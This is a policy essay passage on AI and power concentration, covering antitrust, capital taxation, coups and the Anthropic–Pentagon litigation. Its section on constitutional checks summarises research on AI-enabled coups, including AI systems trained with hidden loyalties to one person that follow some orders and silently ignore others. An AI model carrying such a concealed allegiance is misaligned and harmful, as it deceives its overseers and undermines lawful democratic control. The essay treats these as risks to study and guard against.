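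These cases suggest that competition law can still force one of the world's largest companies to act against its wishes. But it has become much less likely to take assets away, and every remedy has come years after the conduct it addressed.

### Mergers and partnerships in AI

Authorities can act sooner against a merger, because they can review it before the businesses combine. The most important recent test is Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI and use it to harm rivals, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may not lead to any action. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips,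 and in November the sale was still due to close in the first half of 2027, as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports.

A wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and continues under President Trump. Officials have looked at its purchases of two software companies, Run:ai and SchedMD. They have also looked at whether it offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. The Groq deal, which Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* puts at $20 billion, is a challenge for merger control. Instead of an ordinary takeover, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers, which gave it much of what a buyer would gain.

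Authorities can sometimes review such deals anyway. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, as a merger, but cleared it. The CMA was less willing to intervene in cloud companies' large investments in AI developers. It concluded that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic fell outside its merger rules. In March 2025, after 15 months, it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control.

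In a January 2025 report on the same three investors, FTC staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies rights over the developers and required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. These investments may well have helped competition in the short run, since Google was financing a developer that competes with its own models, but the cloud companies profit whichever developer wins.

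### Rules that apply before anyone proves harm

The European Union has tried to avoid long disputes about past conduct by writing some rules in advance. Its Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms pass certain thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. A gatekeeper must follow a list of duties whether or not anyone has shown that it harmed competition.

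Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes how this works for Google, which became a gatekeeper in September 2023 and had to comply from March 2024. Between January and July 2026, the European Commission spelled out what two of the duties require. Google must give competing AI assistants access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses, such as voice activation and permission to act in other apps. It must also share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI services with a search function.

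Six months is fast by the standards of competition law. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* describes a European case under the ordinary rules, about contracts that Google used between 2006 and 2016. The Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019, a court annulled the fine in 2024, and in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended reversing the annulment. Enforcement under the Digital Markets Act can also be delayed. The detailed instructions came more than two years after the date Google had to comply, and Google has appealed against both July decisions and asked for interim relief.

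American judges may reach a similar result less directly. Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the committee overseeing the search remedies has told Judge Mehta that Google could feasibly supply its results to AI companies too. Rules meant for older technology could therefore help AI companies compete with Google in both places.

The European rules let a company grow to any size, as long as it treats others as required. The Act's original list of services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models themselves. The fines so far have also been small. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million for favouring its own services in search and restricting developers in its app store. That is about one day's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in $350 billion in 2024.

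### Is the AI market becoming more concentrated?

Whether such rules are enough depends partly on how strong the leading AI companies' positions are. The market for models looks competitive. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but over the next two years Anthropic, Google and OpenAI repeatedly overtook each other, sometimes within weeks.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run, trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, but it used different measures, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much. A short lag limits what the leading company can charge, because customers will pay extra only for what a slightly older free model can't do. That limit disappears if companies stop publishing their models.

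The inputs to AI are much more concentrated than the models. Nvidia leads in chips and the three big cloud companies lead in computing capacity, and these leaders don't change every few months. Nvidia does compete with AMD and with the chips that Google designs with Broadcom. But Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that an apparent variety of models can hide dependence on a single cloud or chip supplier. Leaving a cloud is also expensive for a customer that has fitted its data, security and staff training to it.

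Capital spending favours the same companies, since they can pay for data centres from their own profits and reserve scarce chips years ahead. More computing power helps them build better models, which attract customers whose money pays for the next data centre. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued for five years, the cost would rise about eightyfold, and few companies could afford to compete. On balance, the evidence suggests that the market for models is competitive but the market for their inputs is concentrated, so the authorities have more reason to worry about the inputs.

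### When AI improves itself

The turnover among leading models occurred while people did most of the research and competitors could hire those people. If AI systems took over the research, a better system might also improve faster.

Imagine two developers whose systems score 110 and 100 on some scale of ability. If both improve by 50% a year, the leader stays 10% ahead indefinitely. But suppose each system's growth rate is proportional to its own score, so that the follower starts at 50% a year and the leader at 55%. A system's score after t years is then

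A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

where A₀ is its starting score and k, which converts ability into research speed, is 0.005. The leader is 57% ahead after 18 months and has 3.7 times the follower's score after 21. For comparison, the advertising case against Google took about 20 months just to reach trial.

The formula soon gives an infinite score, so it can't hold for long. Shortages of chips or slow experiments would probably limit the leader before then, and followers might copy its methods or train on its outputs. But even a milder version would be difficult for competition law to address, because the lead would come from a superior product, which the law permits. The lead might also be hard to see, because a developer could keep its best system for its own research and sell a weaker one, so that the published rankings still looked close.

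### The national-security defence

A dominant AI company could also argue that breaking it up would help China. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how governments that fear their rivals and badly need growth might create a separate legal regime for AI companies, giving those companies an advantage in acquisitions. The companies would then absorb businesses in energy, logistics and many other sectors, and security concerns would draw them into partnership with the state. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, and it depends on how hard and expensive it is to catch up with the leading models.

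American antitrust law has no general exception for national security, but officials can achieve much the same thing by dropping or settling a case. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which did a lot of military work. The Defense Department took AT&T's side, and a settlement in 1956 let it keep the business. In 1981 the Pentagon again asked the Justice Department to drop a case against AT&T, but the head of the antitrust division refused and won the break-up, so the outcome depended on who held that post. When Reuters asked about Nvidia in 2026, a Justice Department spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said the department would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", which is not a usual aim of antitrust enforcement.

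The best reply to the security argument is that a break-up leaves the chips, researchers and models in the country. The government would also have several suppliers to choose from, and none of them could threaten to cut it off. This is less convincing if staying ahead of China requires a training run too expensive for any of the successor companies. In that case the authorities could keep the company intact and make it share what it has developed. The 1956 settlement similarly required AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to almost any American company free of charge. A modern equivalent would give domestic rivals access to the leading model on fair terms. However, it would also give more people the chance to steal the model, which the company would use as an argument against sharing.

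## Can taxation keep wealth dispersed if machines replace labour?

Breaking up a company, as with Standard Oil, doesn't spread its owners' wealth. Governments rely on taxes and tax-funded benefits to do that. But they raise most of the money by taxing work, which is also where most people get their income. Automation could therefore both widen inequality and shrink the budget for reducing it.

### How much depends on wages

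*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Epoch AI economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20% to 40%, which leaves most income for workers. Wages spread income widely because almost everyone can work and nobody can stockpile other people's ability to do so. Assets are much more concentrated. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

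Taxes on labour raise about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* by the American research organisation RAND. RAND simulated the loss of 10% of employment. If displaced workers find no new jobs and a few companies charge monopoly prices for AI, revenue from labour taxes falls by 1.5% of GDP, while revenue from business taxes rises by only 0.2%. If AI companies compete hard instead, prices fall, leaving less profit to tax. Effective competition law could therefore make it harder to raise tax revenue. Lower prices would help customers, but people without wages would still need an income.

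Other countries could suffer more. If labour's share of income fell by ten percentage points, Italy's deficit could more than double as a share of GDP, according to *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times. Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, would be only lightly affected. Higher profits don't automatically replace the lost revenue. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by 30% in a year, but corporate tax receipts collapsed, partly because new rules let companies write off more of their investment.

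The American tax code also encourages automation. Employers owe 7.65% in payroll tax on most wages and none on what they spend on robots. The top federal rate on wages is 37%, compared with 20% on dividends and long-term capital gains.

### Trammell and Patel's argument

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow until something like a war interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour complemented each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy.

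They expect AI to make Piketty right about the future, for these reasons:

- Machines become able to replace workers throughout the economy, instead of mostly making them more productive.
- As machines accumulate, the capital share rises towards 100%.
- Owners who start rich, save patiently and have access to the best investments pull ahead of everyone else.
- Only a high and progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, can then prevent extreme inequality.

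Economists often describe the choice between machines and workers with this production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how readily companies switch between capital and labour. With an elasticity of 2, companies use 2% more machines per worker if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. The capital share is aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r].

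Suppose a is 0.4 and capital per worker rises from 1 unit to 100, with no other change in technology.

| | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Yearly return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.66 | 1.64 | 0.0001 |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 2 | 87% | 21.16 | 2.76 | 0.18 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra machines soon become almost worthless, and owners as a group earn less than at the start. At an elasticity of 2, their total income rises 46-fold. The capital share stays at 40% when the elasticity is 1, falls when it is lower and rises when it is higher. Wages rise in both cases, and by more at an elasticity of 2, so workers could become much richer even as their share of income collapsed.

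When capital's share of income rises, some owners can gain much more than others. If two families start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year, one that reinvests 90% of its return will be about eight times as rich after 30 years as one that reinvests half. Trammell and Patel expect the richest to earn higher returns too, because the fastest-growing companies often stay private and closed to small investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New entrepreneurs now overtake some old fortunes, but that would stop if AI systems founded the new companies and existing owners owned those systems.

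Much of what poorer households own would be of little help to them if machines replaced labour. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

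### Would owners end up with almost all income?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would approach 100%. He points out that people stop adding machines once the return no longer covers depreciation plus the extra they require to put off spending, which might be 3% a year. Fast progress makes them more likely to stop, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI hardware lost 30% of its value a year, a machine would have to earn 33% a year for owners to keep accumulating, however many machines they already had.

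In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on machines starts at 40% and falls towards 16% as owners add more of them. Owners who need a 33% return stop adding machines when capital per worker has roughly doubled, and capital's share of income settles at about 48%. If machines lose only 5% of their value a year, owners need a return of just 8%, so they never stop adding machines and capital's share approaches 100%.

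Albrecht's objection therefore depends heavily on depreciation, which may not stay high. Machines become obsolete quickly while technology is improving quickly, but their earnings depend on how good the technology already is. In the example, inventions that slightly more than doubled output from the same inputs would keep the return above 33% permanently. If progress then slowed, the machines would also hold their value for longer. Albrecht is still right that the capital share could stay at 60% or 70% for decades, with wages continuing to matter.

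People might also keep wanting human nurses, waiters and musicians, which would undermine the premise that machines can replace labour throughout the economy. As machines made other things cheaper, people could spend more of their income on scarce human services, and labour's share could even rise. Trammell and Patel reply that a machine only has to offer something customers consider a close substitute. Even if it can't, this demand may not spread much income if owners save most of theirs. If they save 80% and spend a quarter of the rest on human services, the people providing them get 5% of the owners' income.

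### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Albrecht also disputes the claim that taxing capital would help workers. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they respond to a tax by investing less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again. Companies then have fewer machines per worker, and wages fall.

Suppose, in the same example, that machines lose 30% of their value a year, savers insist on a 3% return, and the government takes half of what machines earn after depreciation. Machines must then earn 36% a year before depreciation, instead of 33%. In the long run, capital per worker falls by 28% and wages fall by 7%. Each worker loses 0.051 units of wages, but the tax raises 0.043 units per worker, so workers are worse off even if they get all the revenue. They would lose less if savers accepted a lower return.

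The objection weakens as wages become less important. If machines lose only 5% of their value a year, they earn at least 11% after depreciation in this example. A 50% tax on that return leaves owners at least 5.5%, so they keep accumulating capital, though more slowly. Once capital per worker reached about 15 times its starting level, the tax would raise more than the economy's total wages. A capital tax could therefore hurt workers during the transition and support them afterwards, so its timing is important.

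Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone comfortable. If output per person grew a hundredfold, for example, a 1% tax shared equally would give each person today's average income. He doesn't mind if other people own galaxies as long as everyone lives well, but he accepts that people have good reason to fear wealth turning into power. A 1% tax would do little to prevent that, because ownership would stay almost as concentrated as before.

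The same problem affects taxes on consumption. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would still let ownership concentrate, so they want a tax that takes a larger proportion of larger fortunes.

Zvi is more worried about the essay's unstated assumptions that people will go on owning the capital and that governments will be able to protect property and collect taxes. If the law let AI systems own property, he would expect them to end up with nearly all of it, since they would be the best investors. In that case, the people who were richest at the start wouldn't stay ahead for long.

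Public ownership is an alternative to taxing private owners, so it challenges the claim that only a tax can prevent extreme inequality. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026) describes a proposal by the US senator Bernie Sanders for a national fund. Companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue would pay a special tax in shares, and the government would eventually hold half of the shares in the largest AI developers. Trammell and Patel note that public ownership wouldn't require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another. But public ownership would reduce economic inequality by giving the state much more economic power, which is also a form of centralisation. Giving the shares to individuals would avoid that if they couldn't quickly sell them back to the rich.

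### Capital can leave

A government that taxes capital more heavily than its neighbours may lose it to them. Owners can move their capital without shipping machines abroad, by letting the old ones wear out and building the replacements elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she reinvests her returns only in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

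Full automation would also remove one of the main reasons for capital to stay in a high-tax country, since a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. Large countries can now threaten tax havens at little cost to themselves. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers. Trammell and Patel fear that such threats would fail against a haven that had attracted enough machines to outgrow its rivals. However, AI might make it easier to monitor an international tax agreement and punish cheats.

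California's vote on a wealth tax in November 2026 gave an idea of how quickly owners can respond. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on residents worth over $1 billion. A Stanford University study cited by CBS News found that departing billionaires had already put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. The study estimated that the tax would raise around $30 billion, while supporters expected $100 billion. Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, Nobel-winning economists who backed the tax, said that venture funding in California had nonetheless grown since the proposal appeared.

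WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that 52% of voters rejected the tax after opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Voters in Washington state, by contrast, upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million. A national wealth tax would be harder to avoid than California's, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. But Hindustan Times notes that only four rich countries raise money from wealth taxes today, down from 11 in 1990.

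### The global minimum tax

The global minimum corporate tax is the best test of whether governments can stop undercutting each other's tax rates. Over 135 countries and territories agreed to it in 2021, in negotiations run through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains that multinationals with revenue above €750 million must pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate.

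Suppose such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It owes another €10 million, leaving aside an exemption for some profits linked to payroll and physical assets. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains that the low-tax country can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can each collect a share.

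The minimum tax is cleverly designed, because a tax haven gains little by staying at 5% if another government will collect the difference. Globes' *האוצר מנסה לקדם מס חברות מינימלי. מה זה אומר?* reports that Israel's finance ministry used this argument when it asked parliament to complete the country's minimum-tax legislation. Critics on the finance committee worried that large companies would leave anyway, and the ministry proposed new tax incentives to keep them.

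In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-up taxes to American companies. A year later the countries in the talks agreed a compromise. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, only the country where a group with an American parent earned its profit can charge a top-up tax on it. An American company's subsidiary in a tax haven therefore faces a top-up only if the haven charges one, while a French company's subsidiary there faces the full set of rules.

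American companies still owe tax at home, at 21% on domestic income and generally at least 14% on foreign income, according to Armitage and Perez (2026) in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. But the American rules pool foreign income, so a company can offset high tax in one country against low tax in another. Armitage and Perez think the exemption may encourage companies to locate in the United States. Most leading AI and chip companies are already there, so the exemption covers many of the businesses whose profits would grow most if machines replaced labour.

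Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax". That seems accurate. More than 60 countries had introduced the tax by August 2026, but the United States was the only country on the OECD's list for the exemption. China, India and Brazil may ask to be added. The countries in the talks have promised to review the effects by 2029 and act if they find a substantial risk of unfair competition.

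Negotiations continue elsewhere too. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) describes plans for governments to check each other's minimum-tax laws, and *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the OECD is to plan further work on digital businesses. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) outlines a separate United Nations convention, through which developing countries hope to gain more say over the taxation of multinationals and wealthy individuals.

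Governments have thus set a minimum corporate tax, but the most powerful of them won an exemption from much of its enforcement. The minimum tax is also far from the one Trammell and Patel have in mind. It applies one low rate to company profits, whether the shareholder is a billionaire or a pension fund, and does nothing to break up large fortunes.

The January compromise also lets countries compete for data centres. A government can offer tax incentives worth up to 5.5% of a group's payroll or of the yearly depreciation on its physical assets there, whichever is higher, without triggering a top-up tax. An operator whose computers depreciate by $2 billion a year could receive $110 million in tax breaks while employing hardly anyone.

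### Taxing what can't move

Taxing land does not drive it abroad or reduce its supply. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, much less than machines might earn. Nobody would want to own land taxed at more than its full rent, so even the highest workable tax could raise only about that 5%. City land earns more because people want to live and work near each other, though that advantage could shrink if production no longer needed people. California may rely more on such taxes in future because voters approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets but not on real estate (Hindustan Times, *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*).

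An owner can't easily move a finished data centre but can build the next one elsewhere. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth less than a fifth of their original value after five years. A government that taxed the site heavily might therefore collect a good deal at first and then lose the replacement investment. The risk is smaller if cheap energy is scarce elsewhere. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the energy and water that data centres use, Infostart reports.

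For now, taxes on AI spending would raise little compared with taxes on wages. The Economist's article in Hindustan Times estimates that Americans spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models, while the national wage bill is $16 trillion. A 10% tax on AI spending would raise at most $70 billion, the same as a wage tax of less than half a percent. It would raise more if companies replaced more workers with AI, unless they bought the service from abroad.

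Governments can avoid that problem by taxing services where people use them instead of where companies produce them. Realtid's *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?* describes a proposal by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, to charge self-driving cars about 88 pence a mile, which could raise around £47 billion a year by 2050. A company couldn't avoid the charge by moving its headquarters and computers out of Britain, because the rides would still take place there. The charge would fund public services, but it wouldn't make ownership of the cars less concentrated. The think tank wants it introduced soon, before self-driving cars become common enough for strong political opposition to develop.

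## Do constitutional checks hold when orders no longer need people to carry them out?

Governments can tax or break up powerful companies only if officials apply the law, and somebody has to stop the government itself from breaking the law. Most democratic constitutions divide power between a legislature, an executive and courts for this purpose, but only the executive commands large numbers of armed people. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". The marshals who enforce American federal court orders work for the Justice Department, and so ultimately for the president.

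Suppose a court orders a prisoner's release and the president tells the prison to ignore the order. The warden's lawyer warns him that the next government could prosecute him if he obeys the president. If he releases the prisoner, the court's order has worked. If he refuses and the police support him, the judge can hold him in contempt but needs other officials to arrest him. Votes in parliament also depend on officials to carry them out. Presidents rarely defy a court this way because they expect enough people to side with it.

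### Seoul and Myanmar

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it, so lawmakers could end it if they managed to meet and vote. An officer in Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes by withholding permission to enter the capital's airspace. The special forces' commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he hadn't obeyed. By about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted unanimously against martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

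Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That seems right, although crowds and parliamentary staff also obstructed the soldiers, and some units still broke into the building. The main effect of the refusals was to give parliament time to vote.

Mass refusal did not reverse the 2021 coup in Myanmar. On 1 February the army detained the country's elected leaders, hours before a new parliament was due to sit. Hundreds of thousands of public employees, including doctors, teachers and railway workers, stopped work, and the economy shrank by nearly a fifth that year. Some soldiers and police officers deserted, but most of the army obeyed, and the security forces killed over 1,000 people in less than seven months. The generals lost much of the countryside in the civil war that followed,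 but they kept the capital and the ministries.

More people refused in Myanmar than in South Korea, but most of them were people, such as teachers, whom the generals could govern without, though badly. The generals couldn't have governed at all without soldiers, so automating armies and police forces matters much more for a coup than automating schools and tax offices.

### What automation would remove

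If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order or to carry it out slowly. Forethought points out that the friction of large bureaucracies also restrains rulers, and automation could remove it. Building systems that reliably do what their operators want doesn't help, because they would also obey an operator who was staging a coup. In the AI-run companies Wei Dai describes, copies of an AI share the same aims, which would help the companies grow. Those shared aims would make the copies a poor safeguard in an army.

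*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report that Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden at Forethought, describes three dangers. A head of state could have government AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company executive could hide a loyalty to himself in the systems his company sells to the government, and each generation of systems could pass it on to the next. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities that nobody else can match. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if systems had hidden loyalties, the plotter might never need to seize the radio stations, because the systems could follow some orders and ignore others.

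If an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one refuses. If 20 copies of one AI system with the same 10% chance replace them, the copies all decide alike, so the chance of any refusal is only 10%. Real officers don't decide independently, since they watch each other, and a president can replace one who refuses. But every replacement takes time and risks a leak. If the AI system did refuse, every copy would refuse, so the president would gain nothing by switching one off. The safeguard would therefore depend on how the system was trained.

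Hadshar finds it worrying that armies buy new technology slowly, though one objection is that this should give everyone plenty of warning. An army with little practice in vetting AI might hold back for years and then adopt it in a rush because a rival had. If one supplier had a large lead, the only systems capable of vetting its products might be its own. A plotter also wouldn't have to automate the whole army, as the coup by 60 troops in Dahomey suggests.

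A better objection is that human refusal was never very reliable. Most of Myanmar's soldiers obeyed. Officials also delay lawful orders from elected governments, which does not protect democracy. An AI system that carried out lawful orders promptly and refused unlawful ones would do better on both counts, if governments were willing to use it.

### Checks that work at human speed

South Korea's lawmakers needed about two and a half hours to meet and vote. If an automated force had sealed the building in 20 minutes, they would still have had the constitutional right to do so, but no chance to use it. Hadshar worries more broadly that technological change could become too fast for people to understand what is happening and object in time. Forethought likewise expects ordinary human oversight to struggle to keep up with AI. It suggests that legislatures and courts may have to work at machine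 speed too, but admits it has no great answers about how they could do so while staying democratic.

Courts already struggle to keep up with ordinary bureaucracies, as the years-long competition cases show. They can act faster in an emergency, but a court order that takes two days is of little use against an action that takes two hours and cannot be reversed.

Human checks may be easier to keep on the use of force at home than abroad. A missile-defence system might have only seconds to respond, so waiting for a committee's approval could be fatal, but arresting an opposition leader is not as urgent. A law could therefore require delays and human approval for the use of force inside the country without slowing down defence against a foreign attack. Forethought suggests, among other measures, requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, limiting how much autonomous force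 one person can command, and restricting where the weapons work. These rules would put back some of the people whom automation removes, but far fewer of them, and a few officials are easier to choose for their loyalty than thousands of soldiers.

### What the law doesn't cover

Few such rules exist. In the United States, Forethought notes, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, although it might eventually command whole units. Surveillance law also has gaps. American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without the warrant they might otherwise need, and AI makes it much cheaper to search that data for political opponents.

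Suppliers can't easily fill these gaps. Government contracts often forbid an AI company to keep records of what users typed or what the system replied, so the company can't tell whether officials are breaking its terms. Governments have good reason to keep military secrets off a supplier's computers, but these clauses leave the legislature as the main outside check, and its members often have neither access to classified programmes nor staff who understand the technology.

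Forethought is fairly optimistic about changing American law. Congress passes few bills, but it has to pass one for the armed forces and another for the intelligence agencies every year, and members can add AI rules to them. Forethought accepts that some rules would slow AI adoption and that protecting a democracy is worthwhile only if it can survive foreign competition, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

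### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a company can act as a check on the government in place of officers reluctant to follow orders. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the department's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

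In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

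Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The department formally designated the company a risk in early March and ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

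| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |
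| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government's case had largely collapsed. Officials had claimed that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, then abandoned the claim. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he called it a security threat. But she didn't order the government to keep buying Claude. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the department remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

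The appeals court applied a broader statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority counted training Claude to decline certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered its motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now punish any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

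Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. At the start of December, the court had apparently not decided. The Department of War could therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies could use Claude.

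### Can a company's refusal replace a soldier's?

The courts restrained the government. Judge Lin struck down the orders that would have cut Anthropic off from every agency and every defence contractor's private business. But neither court could make the department accept the two limits Anthropic had asked for in the negotiations. The department could use other suppliers instead. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work to them by October.

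The move took time, and the department kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a government for months, much longer than the officer in Seoul did. But Anthropic couldn't use that delay to enforce its terms. Judge Lin found that its limits on military use were purely contractual, and it couldn't directly see what the department did with Claude, whereas a soldier who receives an unlawful order knows what he has been told to do.

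Competition between AI companies weakens this kind of refusal. If five companies sell similar systems, a government needs only one willing supplier. A monopolist's refusal would be much harder to get around, but a monopoly would give an unelected chief executive a veto over the armed forces, which is itself a concentration of power. Competition law and corporate refusal therefore work against each other as safeguards.

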